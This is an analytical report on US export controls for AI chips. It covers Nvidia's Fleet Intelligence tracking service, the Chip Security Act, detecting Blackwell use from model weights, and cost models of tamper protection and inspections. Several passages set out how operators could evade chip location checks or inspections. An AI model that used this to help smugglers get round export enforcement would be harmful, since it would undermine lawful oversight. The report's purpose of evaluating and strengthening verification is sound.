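The Commerce Department has started to regulate rental directly. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, certain shipments to overseas data centres need a licence if those centres supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or some other countries. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore,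 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the department considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department require licenses for remote access itself when a use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Nvidia has asked Congress to give the new rules a statutory basis. These measures need no new chip features, but they rely on operators to be honest about their customers.

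### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the first system from a leading chip maker that customers can use to show American export officials where their AI chips are. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring data centres and made it generally available in May 2026. The service is free, and most of its functions help customers find chips that are overheating, failing or idle.

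The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on the server next to the AI chips. Nvidia says the agent collects telemetry (routine measurements of power, temperature, errors, memory traffic and network links) and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent can read the chips' settings but not change them. Nvidia has published the source code so customers can see what the agent collects.

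The service can also use attestation to check a chip's firmware and configuration, once a day or whenever the customer asks. Nvidia itself acts as the verifier and returns a pass or fail.

Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations, support this check within Fleet Intelligence. The service monitors chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but does not attest them, even though they have device keys. The restricted chips that C4ADS traced through Southeast Asia were A100s, H100s and chips based on the AD102 design, all older than Blackwell, so the service could not have attested any of them.

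There is much less public information about the location check. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. It compares the accuracy to that of IP geolocation, which estimates a computer's position from its internet address and usually identifies the country more reliably than the city. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives a second-hand figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that ping-based verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

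Under the delay formula given earlier, 32 km corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. Precision of 32 km would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city, so a smuggler could move chips to another local warehouse unnoticed before shipping them on.

Nvidia's technical description from May 2026 covers inventory, health checks and attestation, but doesn't mention timing. It therefore leaves open whether Nvidia times the same reply that the chip signs, which a sound location check requires. If Nvidia times an ordinary message from the host server and checks the chip's signature separately, the delay locates the server that runs the agent. The signature would prove that a genuine chip exists, but not that it is in that server.

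### What the operator controls

According to Nvidia's documentation page *Architecture*, telemetry passes from the chip through Nvidia's driver and two layers of monitoring software before it reaches the agent. All of this software runs on the operator's own server, and sending the results to Nvidia is an optional last step.

NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, shows how much the system depends on the operator's cooperation. The operator enrols each machine and can later withdraw it. The operator can also stop the agent at any time or run it offline, in which case the data go to a local file. When enrolling a machine, the operator may name its "compute zone", a group of machines at one site, and can later change or delete the name. If a dashboard lists 5,000 chips in the Singapore zone, that location is therefore what the operator entered.

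These choices make sense for the product's original purpose. A company looking for its own faulty chips has no reason to falsify the data, and it would object to a supplier's program having permanent control of its servers. When the software is used for export enforcement, the operator is also the suspect and may have a reason to falsify the data.

| Information | Where it comes from | What the operator can do |
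|---|---|---|
| Firmware and configuration (Blackwell and Vera Rubin only) | Measurements that the chip signs and Nvidia's service checks | Withhold them; forging them would require a break in the chip's protection |
| Power, temperature and use | Driver and monitoring software on the host | Change them before they leave the building |
| Compute zone | A label set by the operator | Enter any name |
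| Estimated location | Delay to Nvidia's servers | Lengthen the delay; whether it could do more depends on details that Nvidia hasn't published |
| Whether a report arrives at all | The agent and the network connection | Stop it |

Only the system in the first row has cryptographic protection against the operator. That protection is no stronger than the chip's own security, and Nvidia doesn't promise that the chip will withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

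An operator that wanted to smuggle chips would probably not need to attack anything, because it could withdraw the machines from the service and ship them. Nvidia would then stop receiving reports, but its guide gives decommissioning as a normal reason for withdrawing a machine, so somebody would have to visit the site to find out whether the chips had been scrapped or sold. A buyer that never enrolled its chips would leave no gap in the reports.

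Even if a smuggled chip reported from China, Nvidia could not switch it off. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could probably still use the data to work out how the chip got there, which might help expose the company that sold it.

### The requirement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. These companies would use the tool to show the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still where they should be.

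This differs from an optional service because a neocloud that wants more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies servers to customers in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would readily adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. He was more worried that the new export rules would slow honest buyers and cast suspicion on a whole region.

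Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked this number, and that Nvidia hasn't said how many chips are in use altogether. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly four million data-centre chips were shipped in 2023, so the tool covers the equivalent of less than 3% of that year's shipments. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion would have bought about 150,000 chips at $30,000 each, which is more than the tool covers, although the number would be lower if the money went on complete servers, which cost more per chip.

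Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which chip generations it covers or whether BIS will receive data outside audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no published penalties or enforcement procedure for neoclouds that refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will verify location during an audit.

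The requirement covers neoclouds like Megaspeed, so it applies to the largest suspected smuggling route. It doesn't obviously apply to the others, because universities and distributors that disappear after one shipment aren't neoclouds. Huang told the Senate committee that no company could stop smuggling alone.

### What the Chip Security Act asks for

The Chip Security Act would make verification, now one supplier's condition of sale, a legal requirement. As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had cleared the Act for the annual defence bill with minimal changes, according to Eastland, but Congress had not released the final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances are good.

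The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the most detailed public version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Rehman has no legal background, so the quotations are more useful than the interpretation.

That version defines the required mechanism as broadly as the 2025 bill did, and explicitly accepts periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and Rehman reads the text as requiring only one of about four options. The requirement applies only as far as practicable and only to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, so it would not at first include a secure enclosure that still needs years of development.

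| Provision | Version of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a basic mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the department finds them appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

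If the Act became law at the end of 2026 with these deadlines, the basic mechanism would be due by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030, if the department wanted them at all. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but the department could act sooner.

The reporting rule would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. It explicitly covers evidence that somebody has tried to disable, spoof or falsify the mechanism. The rule is well designed in one respect, because getting no response from a chip would also count as a failure to confirm. An operator who stopped the software would therefore trigger a report, provided that someone had registered the chip and was expecting a response.

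Rehman's best criticism is that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which don't have to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date could bring in borrowed chips to fool inspectors, as prosecutors say the dummy servers were meant to do. Another provision would let the department record every exported chip's location and user but wouldn't require it to, so the register that the reporting rule depends on might never exist.

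### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, SIA and TechNet, another industry group, had asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility first. They warned in their letter that the measures could cost too much and still fail.

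Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives said of the proposal in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster's recollection alone would be weak evidence because he wants the bill to pass, but less than three weeks later Nvidia was promoting its own tool for verifying chip locations, which makes his account much easier to believe.

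Supporters can also point to a demonstration of ping-based verification on H100s, which Transformer says used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. IAPS researchers estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They expect a worldwide system to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different tasks. Nvidia can probably locate the chips of a customer who cooperates, but nobody has published a test of whether it can locate those of a customer trying to deceive it. The SIA's word "untested" is therefore fair for the case that matters most. "Infeasible" is a poor description of the bill, because the bill would accept site visits as an alternative.

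Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that operators could disable location checks fairly easily or route the replies through other machines. The first objection is sound, which is why the reporting rule has to cover chips that stop replying. The second is weaker, because an extra machine on the route delays the signed reply and so makes the chip appear farther away. It is stronger if the chip's key has leaked, or if the server times a message that the chip didn't sign. Hoefer also expects honest companies to bear most of the burden while smugglers carry on through intermediaries. He prefers better vetting of customers and closer supervision of resellers, which would also help against rental.

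Other opponents worry about losing sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat communications satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he fears chip buyers will also avoid American products. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Compulsory tracking didn't exist yet, so it can't have caused that growth, and Beijing's distrust of American chips also encouraged it. The satellite example is still a fair warning that customers outside China might switch suppliers if they have a choice.

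### Traces of the chip in a finished model

In November 2026, a group called UnemploymentLabs published a way to learn which chips a developer had used without relying on information from the chips or their owner. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes the method, which examines a model's published weights for traces of the hardware that generated their starting values.

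Before training begins, software fills the model with random numbers. They are only pseudo-random: the same starting seed and the same procedure always give the same numbers. The chip divides this work among its streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations in parallel. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 of these units, Blackwell chips in the B series have 148, and the GB versions have 152. Each unit runs 2,048 threads, or parallel strands of work, so the totals are

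Hopper: 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads

Blackwell B: 148 × 2,048 = 303,104 threads

Blackwell GB: 152 × 2,048 = 311,296 threads

In a simplified version, each thread fills one weight, then the threads start again. The 300,000th weight would come from the first round on a Blackwell chip, but from the second round on a Hopper chip, which runs out of threads after 270,336. The two chips therefore arrange their random numbers in different patterns. Training changes the weights, so the method works only if enough of the original pattern survives to be detected statistically.

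The researchers repeated the starting procedure on the same kinds of chip and compared the results with published models. They found Blackwell patterns in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-Flash. The match disappeared when they assumed a different number of units or threads, which suggests that the method doesn't simply find patterns everywhere. An AMD chip could in principle reproduce the layout, but the researchers ruled this out for DeepSeek V4 by also comparing the weight values.

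The United States doesn't allow Blackwell sales to China, but the researchers stress that the finding doesn't prove smuggling. The pattern doesn't show where the chips were or how the developer got access to them. A developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would leave the same pattern as one that had smuggled them into China, and the renter may not have broken any rule at the time. The method also can't identify an individual chip or distinguish two products with the same number of units.

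Filling in a model's first random numbers is a tiny part of the work of training it, so a Blackwell pattern doesn't by itself prove that Blackwells did the months of training that followed. It would be odd to use scarce chips only for the first step, but a regulator who needed proof would have to look for other evidence.

The method also works only on models whose weights are public, and only if the developer used the usual software in the usual way. Now that the method is known, a developer could change how it generates the starting values and leave no recognisable pattern, without tampering with a chip. The evidence is therefore most convincing for models released before the method became known.

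Even so, it can be used when an operator has withdrawn a chip from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, because the operator can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. If a model showed a Blackwell pattern and its developer had no licensed access to Blackwell chips, investigators would have a reason to examine the developer's suppliers and cloud contracts, even if every registered chip had passed its checks.

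## Weighing the cost of protection against the threat

A government that wants trustworthy reports from AI chips could pay for landmark servers, inspectors, secure enclosures or guards at a few large data centres. The best choice depends on who is likely to cheat and how much each measure costs. Reasonably good price data has been published for the simplest measures, but almost none for the strongest.

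### The price of checking

*Tracking AI Chips* (Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, CSET, 2026) compares ways to locate exported chips. To qualify, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, as Feldgoise explained in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The team considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation by satellite, by the layout of the surrounding network, or by ping times. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria. All the other methods fell short on security, including inventory tools, the category closest to most of what Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does. IAPS similarly considers ping times much harder to falsify than satellite positions.

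The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of the two qualifying methods and the expected number of diverted chips each would detect. Ping-based verification detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably be a ping system with a small number of physical inspections.

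The team accounted for tampering in the security criterion, which a method had to meet before they compared its costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would force smugglers to spend money to get around them. This would deter some smuggling, but he called the amount "unknowable". The simulation's main result is therefore about detection, and a government can't use it to tell how many chips would stay out of China.

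A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why pinging does so well, and how much tampering it would take to change the result. Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million exported chips. An inspector costs $200,000 a year including travel and examines 1,000 chips, the rate that Shavit assumed. Each examination costs $200, and only one in 100 uncovers a diversion, so each discovery costs $20,000. Now suppose a ping network costs $12.5 million a year, the top of the IAPS researchers' range for a worldwide system, and exposes half of the diverted chips. Each discovery then costs $2,500. The network would cost as much per discovery as inspections only if smugglers hid all but 625 of the 10,000 chips from it. Smugglers working separately would struggle to do that, but a class break that let anyone copy a device key might make it easy.

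Inspections are much cheaper when the inspector knows where to go. At a site where a fifth of the chips are missing, finding each missing chip would cost $1,000. The ping network can help find such sites, which is a good reason to combine the two methods, as CSET recommends. Avellar likewise considers on-site inspections too labour-intensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Inspecting all one million chips in the example would cost $200 million a year, or 44% of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027.

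Avellar also notes that ping-based checks reveal little about chips during shipping and storage. If a shell company resold its chips before anyone installed them, no reply would ever come from the wrong country. The authority would notice only if it had a register of the chips and a date by which each should start reporting.

Inspectors can also be dishonest. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* (2026) reports that checks on Nvidia-powered servers are often left to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell more of them. It also cites a New York Times report that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. More visits by the same inspectors would not fix this. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors, which would also spare it from hiring all the inspectors itself.

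### The price of protecting the chip

IAPS estimated that a software-only location system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The worldwide network in the example above costs more, but $12.5 million a year is only $12.50 per chip for a million chips. Neither figure includes stronger protection for the device key, on which the system depends.

Adding secure hardware need not cost much either. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* cites an estimate by the chip maker Infineon that secure location tracking turns a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. But a secure microcontroller, which is a small, simple processor, protects only itself and not the rest of the board.

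Manufacturers do not appear to have published a price for a secure enclosure that fits an AI accelerator. Aarne and Petrie discussed security costs of 5% to 10% of a device's price, but only as an illustration. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so 5% to 10% would be $1,250 to $2,500 per chip.

The purchase price also leaves out the cost of failures. If owners are never allowed to open an enclosure and 1.5% of single-chip enclosures need a repair each year, as in the earlier example, the expected loss is $375 per chip per year. That is $1,500 over four years, which could exceed the price of the enclosure. A government comparing enclosures with inspections would need to include this loss. O'Gara and colleagues list operational impact, along with cost, among the questions researchers still have to answer.

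### The attacker's sum

Someone who tampers for money will stop if tampering becomes unprofitable. Let *N* be the number of chips altered, *g* the gain per chip, and *m* the cost of the work on each chip. If the authorities catch the attacker, which happens with probability *q*, the loss is *L* per chip. Working out the attack costs a one-off amount *F*. The expected profit is *Ng* − *Nm* − *NqL* − *F*, so tampering pays when

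*N* × (*g* − *m* − *q*·*L*) > *F*

For an invented example, let *g* be $10,000, *m* $3,000, *q* 0.1, *L* $30,000 and *F* $20 million. The expected loss from being caught is 0.1 × $30,000, or $3,000 per chip, which leaves a margin of $4,000. The attacker breaks even at

$20 million ÷ $4,000 = 5,000 chips

An attacker with 1,000 chips would lose money, while one with 50,000 would expect a profit of $180 million. If better protection raises *m* to $7,000, the margin falls to zero, so the attacker cannot recover the cost of the research, however many chips they have.

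Now suppose that this better protection costs $500 per chip. The defender then spends $500 to impose $4,000 of extra work for each chip that an attacker wants to alter, but also has to protect the chips of honest owners. Protecting a million chips costs $500 million. If only 50,000 of them would ever have gone to owners who would tamper with them, the defender has paid $10,000 for each chip at risk, which is as much as the attacker hoped to gain from it.

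Protecting every chip could still be worth the money, because the harm from a misused chip may be far greater than the cheat's profit. The government would get better value if it could tell in advance which chips are most at risk. If all 50,000 at-risk chips were in one fifth of the market, protecting only that fifth would cost $100 million, or $2,000 per chip at risk. Smugglers would then look for chips in the other four-fifths, so the saving might not last.

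The same attacker would also lose the profit if *q* rose from 10% to about 23%, or if *L* rose from $30,000 to $70,000. Unannounced inspections can raise *q* and heavier court penalties can raise *L*, without any need for new chips. A government should therefore compare the cost of protection with the cost of catching more cheats and punishing them more harshly.

Real prices suggest that a gain of around $10,000 is plausible for an H100, though they don't establish it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) mentions a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. That is twice the Playbook's price of $25,000 for the chip alone. The difference also has to cover the rest of the server, so any smuggling premium must be less than $25,000 per chip.

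### When one flaw opens every chip

A class break reduces *m* almost to zero. In the example, the margin rises to $7,000 and the attacker needs only about 2,900 chips to break even. This happens even if the manufacturer has already paid for protection meant to raise *m* to $7,000, because the attacker can skip the work that the protection made expensive.

| Change to the example | Margin per chip | Break-even |
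|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | 5,000 chips |
| Work per chip rises to $5,000 | $2,000 | 10,000 chips |
| Work per chip rises to $7,000 | $0 | Never |
| Chance of being caught falls to 5% | $5,500 | About 3,600 chips |
| Chance of being caught rises to 20% | $1,000 | 20,000 chips |
| Class break, with the same research cost | $7,000 | About 2,900 chips |
| Class break that costs $40 million to find | $7,000 | About 5,700 chips |

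Doubling the cost of finding the flaw brings the break-even point only slightly above where it started. To make a class break unprofitable across a million chips, the research would have to cost $7 billion, seven times the largest budget in RAND's ranking of attackers. The discoverer could also sell the method. Ten smugglers with 1,000 chips each couldn't afford the research separately, but their combined 10,000 chips would more than cover it. If a university publishes the attack, later attackers pay almost nothing for the research.

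A defender can't count on firmware flaws being too expensive to find, so it should also plan to limit how long attackers can use them. Suppose an attacker can use a flaw to alter 500 chips a week. If the manufacturer replaces the faulty firmware within four weeks and verifiers reject the old version, the attacker reaches only 2,000 chips and loses money. If the fix takes a year, the attacker reaches 26,000. The manufacturer needs people who look for flaws, a fast way to distribute fixes, and device keys that it can replace safely. Money for testing before production is best spent on the permanent boot code, because no update can fix it.

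Researchers may also be neglecting ordinary design mistakes in favour of more dramatic threats. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) reviewed work on tampering with circuit boards and found that many recent papers proposed new electrical measurements or inspection technologies but rarely discussed implementation errors or security architecture. These papers often cited the same well-known stories of hidden implants and intercepted shipments. The review covers circuit boards in general rather than governed AI chips, but it still supports checking the firmware and overall design before buying an elaborate physical defence, because one mistake there could cancel the benefit of protecting a million chips.

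### Where the sum breaks down

In the sum, *g* is a market price, but a government may want chips for reasons the market doesn't price in. According to CNAS's 2025 paper, only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. A Chinese developer might therefore pay a lot for American chips, and a state that saw them as important to its security might pay more. CNAS (2023) reports that about $570 million worth of American chips reached Russia from Hong Kong and mainland China in 2022 despite sanctions.

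The gain *g* also depends on the developer's alternatives. A developer that can legally rent an H100 in Malaysia has less reason to buy a smuggled one, which lowers *g*. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, an interview about the November 2026 export rules, estimates that foreign cloud services supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If the new rules cut off much of that supply, smuggled chips will become more valuable, and protection that was sufficient before may no longer be. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk, "When you close some loopholes, others become more important." The rented work might instead move to data centres in the United States, which the new rules do not cover. *g* would then rise less, but the controls would also achieve less.

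Nobody knows *q*. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg, because investigators see only the schemes they have uncovered, and it matters a lot whether 50% or 90% remains hidden. Even a good estimate of that share wouldn't establish *q*, the chance that somebody suffers the loss *L*, because investigators may learn that chips have reached China without identifying the seller. In the table, increasing *q* from 5% to 20% raises the break-even from about 3,600 chips to 20,000, so a moderate error in *q* could make a useless defence look effective. Smugglers also act on the risk they believe they face, and secret enforcement has little effect on that belief.

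The loss *L* is nearly as doubtful. According to CNAS's 2025 paper, China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. ChinaTalk describes the record on chips as "zero consequences for three million chips". For a company that doubts the authorities will ever prosecute, *L* may be close to zero, whatever the legal penalty. ChinaTalk argues that export controls need a "BNP Paribas moment", a reference to the French bank that pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. A penalty of that size for a chip reseller or server maker would change the calculations of every other company in the trade, without adding to the cost of each chip.

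### A smuggler

Most known smugglers have had no reason to tamper, because their chips didn't check anything. For them, *m* is zero and *F* is the price of a shell company, perhaps $5,000. With the other values from the example unchanged, the margin is $7,000 per chip, so one chip covers the cost of the company. If a location check cost $1 million to break and $3,000 per chip to evade, a smuggler would need at least 250 chips to break even, which would shut out many small operators. Both the $5,000 and the $1 million are far below the $20 million in the original example.

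Larger smugglers could afford more expensive attacks. GZERO Media reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people over 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million, that were allegedly shipped to China. In another case, the US Justice Department charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with illegally routing $510 million worth of servers. A group that handles $510 million could pay for a $1 million attack, but it would still need engineers who could carry out the attack, and those engineers would be additional witnesses.

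Firmware security, a ping network and a few inspections give the most protection for the money against this kind of attacker. At $12.50 per chip per year, the network costs much less than a $500 enclosure, and it works on chips already in use if the manufacturer can update their firmware. AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect check could alert BIS early to suspicious activity, speeding up investigations and making smugglers more likely to be caught. A smuggler who evades the check on 90% of his shipments may still lose his whole operation because of the other 10%.

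Semiconductor Engineering describes another check that could be cheap, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together without revealing their exact location. A smuggler who wanted 20 servers from a data centre would then have to take the whole group or explain why some had stopped responding. The check wouldn't help when a whole shipment goes missing before installation, because the servers have no neighbours yet. It also wouldn't catch a buyer who moves everything at once, though a ping to an outside landmark might.

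Raising *L* is difficult because the smuggler can abandon the shell company. Resellers, server makers and their sales staff have more to lose. If the authorities held a reseller responsible for chips that never began reporting, the reseller would have to check its customers more carefully. Avellar proposes searching company records for hidden owners before a sale. This costs far less than protecting every chip, but it can't show what happens to the chips afterwards.

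### A company under domestic rules

An AI developer under domestic regulation usually has a well-known address, thousands of employees and a plan to buy more chips. The regulator can send inspectors, demand records and question staff. The company therefore has much more to lose than a smuggler if it is caught tampering with chips, even if it can afford a better laboratory.

Suppose a company with 100,000 chips alters 10,000 of them to hide a training run and gains $10,000 per altered chip, or $100 million in total. If the regulator finds out, the company loses $1 billion in fines and delayed purchases, which is $100,000 per altered chip. Even if the chips have no useful protection, so that *m* and *F* are zero, the company expects to lose money if the chance of being caught is above 10%.

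Tamper evidence could raise the chance well beyond that. If an examination recognises an altered chip half the time, examining 30 chips chosen at random gives a 78% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At $200 each, the examinations would cost $6,000, while $500 of extra protection on all the company's chips would cost $50 million. Even if the visit cost a hundred times as much as the examinations, it would be much cheaper than the protection.

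For this kind of company, tamper evidence with unannounced inspections is the best option, provided outsiders have tried hard to defeat the seals and failed. Secure firmware is still necessary because a software attack might leave every seal intact. Part of the $50 million saved could fund people who look for such attacks and rewards for employees who report them.

This result also depends on the penalty being in proportion to the gain. If the hidden training run would produce a model worth $2 billion, the gain is $200,000 per altered chip, and a $1 billion penalty wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain. The regulator could raise the fine or confiscate the model, which would remove most of the gain. Confiscation works only if the company hasn't already sold or published the model, so a rule against very valuable training runs needs checks that can detect a violation during the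 run.

Companies may also object that inspections could expose trade secrets. O'Gara and colleagues want hardware mechanisms to protect chip owners against such leaks, and a signed report containing only the required facts could let a regulator visit less often. A modest security module might therefore be worth its price even where inspections are available, mainly because it would reduce intrusion. It would also provide stronger resistance to attack.

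### A state under a treaty

A state that cheats on a treaty may care little about profit. Suppose it values a forbidden model at $5 billion and needs 10,000 altered chips to train it, so that *g* is $500,000 per chip. If *m* is $7,000 and *qL* is $3,000, as before, the protection that made tampering unprofitable for the smuggler would cost the state only 2% of its gain. The formula gives a break-even of 41 chips, but that number is meaningless here because the state gains nothing until it has enough altered chips to train the model.

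Raising *m* further would help little. To cancel out the gain from tampering, the loss from being caught would have to be about $49 billion if the chance of detection were 10%, or about $5.5 billion if it were 90%. Trade sanctions or the collapse of a treaty could plausibly cost a large country that much. A verifier therefore gains more from reliable detection than from making each chip a few thousand dollars more expensive to tamper with. Detection also gives the other parties time to respond, which matters if no penalty would deter the state.

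Spreading money over every chip is also less effective when a few altered devices can join two clusters or falsify a count. Spending $500 to protect each of a million chips would take $500 million. The same sum could instead provide $25 million for each of 20 large data centres, enough for 25 inspectors and guards at each site for five years at $200,000 per person per year. If the sites had 10,000 network devices whose alteration would be especially harmful, the $500 million could provide $50,000 of protection for each device.

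For a treaty, protecting selected sites is the best use of the money. The parties would keep the largest training clusters at declared locations and pay for permanent inspectors, seals, power meters and protected devices on the links between clusters. They should choose sites by what work the sites can do, because a state could train a forbidden model at a medium-sized site if all the large ones were guarded. They also have to spend some of the budget looking for undeclared sites. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. If a company can obtain that many chips by deception, a treaty verifier can't assume that the declared sites hold all of a state's chips.

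Full enclosures that disable the chip have a narrower use in slowing down a state that openly abandons the treaty. Their value depends on how long the state would need to defeat 10,000 of them, and nobody outside government appears to know. The other parties might consider a year's delay worth far more than $500 per chip, but a two-week delay would be worth very little to them. A government should therefore pay for prototypes and independent attacks on them before it pays for enclosures on every chip.

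### Whether to begin before the threat is clear

Lennart Heim, who studies how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, has cautioned against adopting hardware-enabled mechanisms prematurely. The attacks on server processors support his caution. If a law had required export checks to rely on those processors' attestation, the checks would now depend on products that researchers have broken and that the manufacturers don't plan to protect against some physical attacks. Changing the law would take time, and chips already sold would keep the flaw.

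Early requirements could also drive away buyers. CSIS warns that foreign customers may turn away from suppliers with links to the United States. If the mechanism later proved easy to defeat, the government would have put those sales at risk for little assurance. The industry groups that asked Congress for a feasibility review have a commercial reason to prefer delay, but it's reasonable to test a design before making it compulsory.

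Advocates reply that the tools will not exist when governments need them unless someone starts early. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing now can reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements, which would give governments more political options. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, gives the example of a treaty to pause training. Today, such a treaty would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. With working tools, the data centres could start up again for permitted uses, so a government would give up less by signing. The author disclaims expertise, but the reasoning doesn't depend on inside knowledge.

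Rehman objects to the Chip Security Act's deadlines because some fall later than when Rehman expects AI to become dangerous. Anyone who expects slower progress will find this objection weaker. But delays matter even if progress is slow, because a new hardware feature reaches only chips made after it is introduced. If Nvidia kept shipping data-centre chips at its estimated 2023 rate, a two-year delay would put about eight million more chips into use without the feature.

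Starting too early has a cost on the same scale. A mandate that put $500 of faulty protection into each of those eight million chips would waste $4 billion. Faults that can't be corrected afterwards matter most. A manufacturer can replace a poor ping protocol with a firmware update, but it can't remove a badly designed disabling circuit from chips in other people's data centres.

Research is much cheaper than either mistake. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for adapting tamper-evident seals and designing an open guarantee processor total 12 to 50 person-years. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that would cost $6 million to $25 million, at most 5% of the $500 million in the earlier example. A government could fund this work without committing to a mandate, and would learn some of the values missing from the attacker's calculation. Independent teams could measure *m* by attacking prototypes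 and *q* by hiding altered chips from inspectors.

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook proposes compliance in stages because some mechanisms could be ready soon while others need years of research. It cites as a model a BIS authorisation that required data-centre operators to be able to verify, by pinging chips or by other accepted methods, that the chips had stayed in the approved country. The Trump administration abandoned the wider rule in May 2025, so the model never had a proper trial. CSET's recommendation is similarly flexible, since BIS would at first accept any method that met the four criteria.

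Avellar suggests that governments use export controls to test verification methods that future treaties may need. A location check that fails against smugglers is very unlikely to work against a state, and governments would discover the weakness while the consequences were still limited. Even if the check worked against smugglers, it might fail against a state, which has better laboratories and may have far more to gain. Teams with a state's resources would therefore have to try to defeat the equipment before a treaty relied on it.
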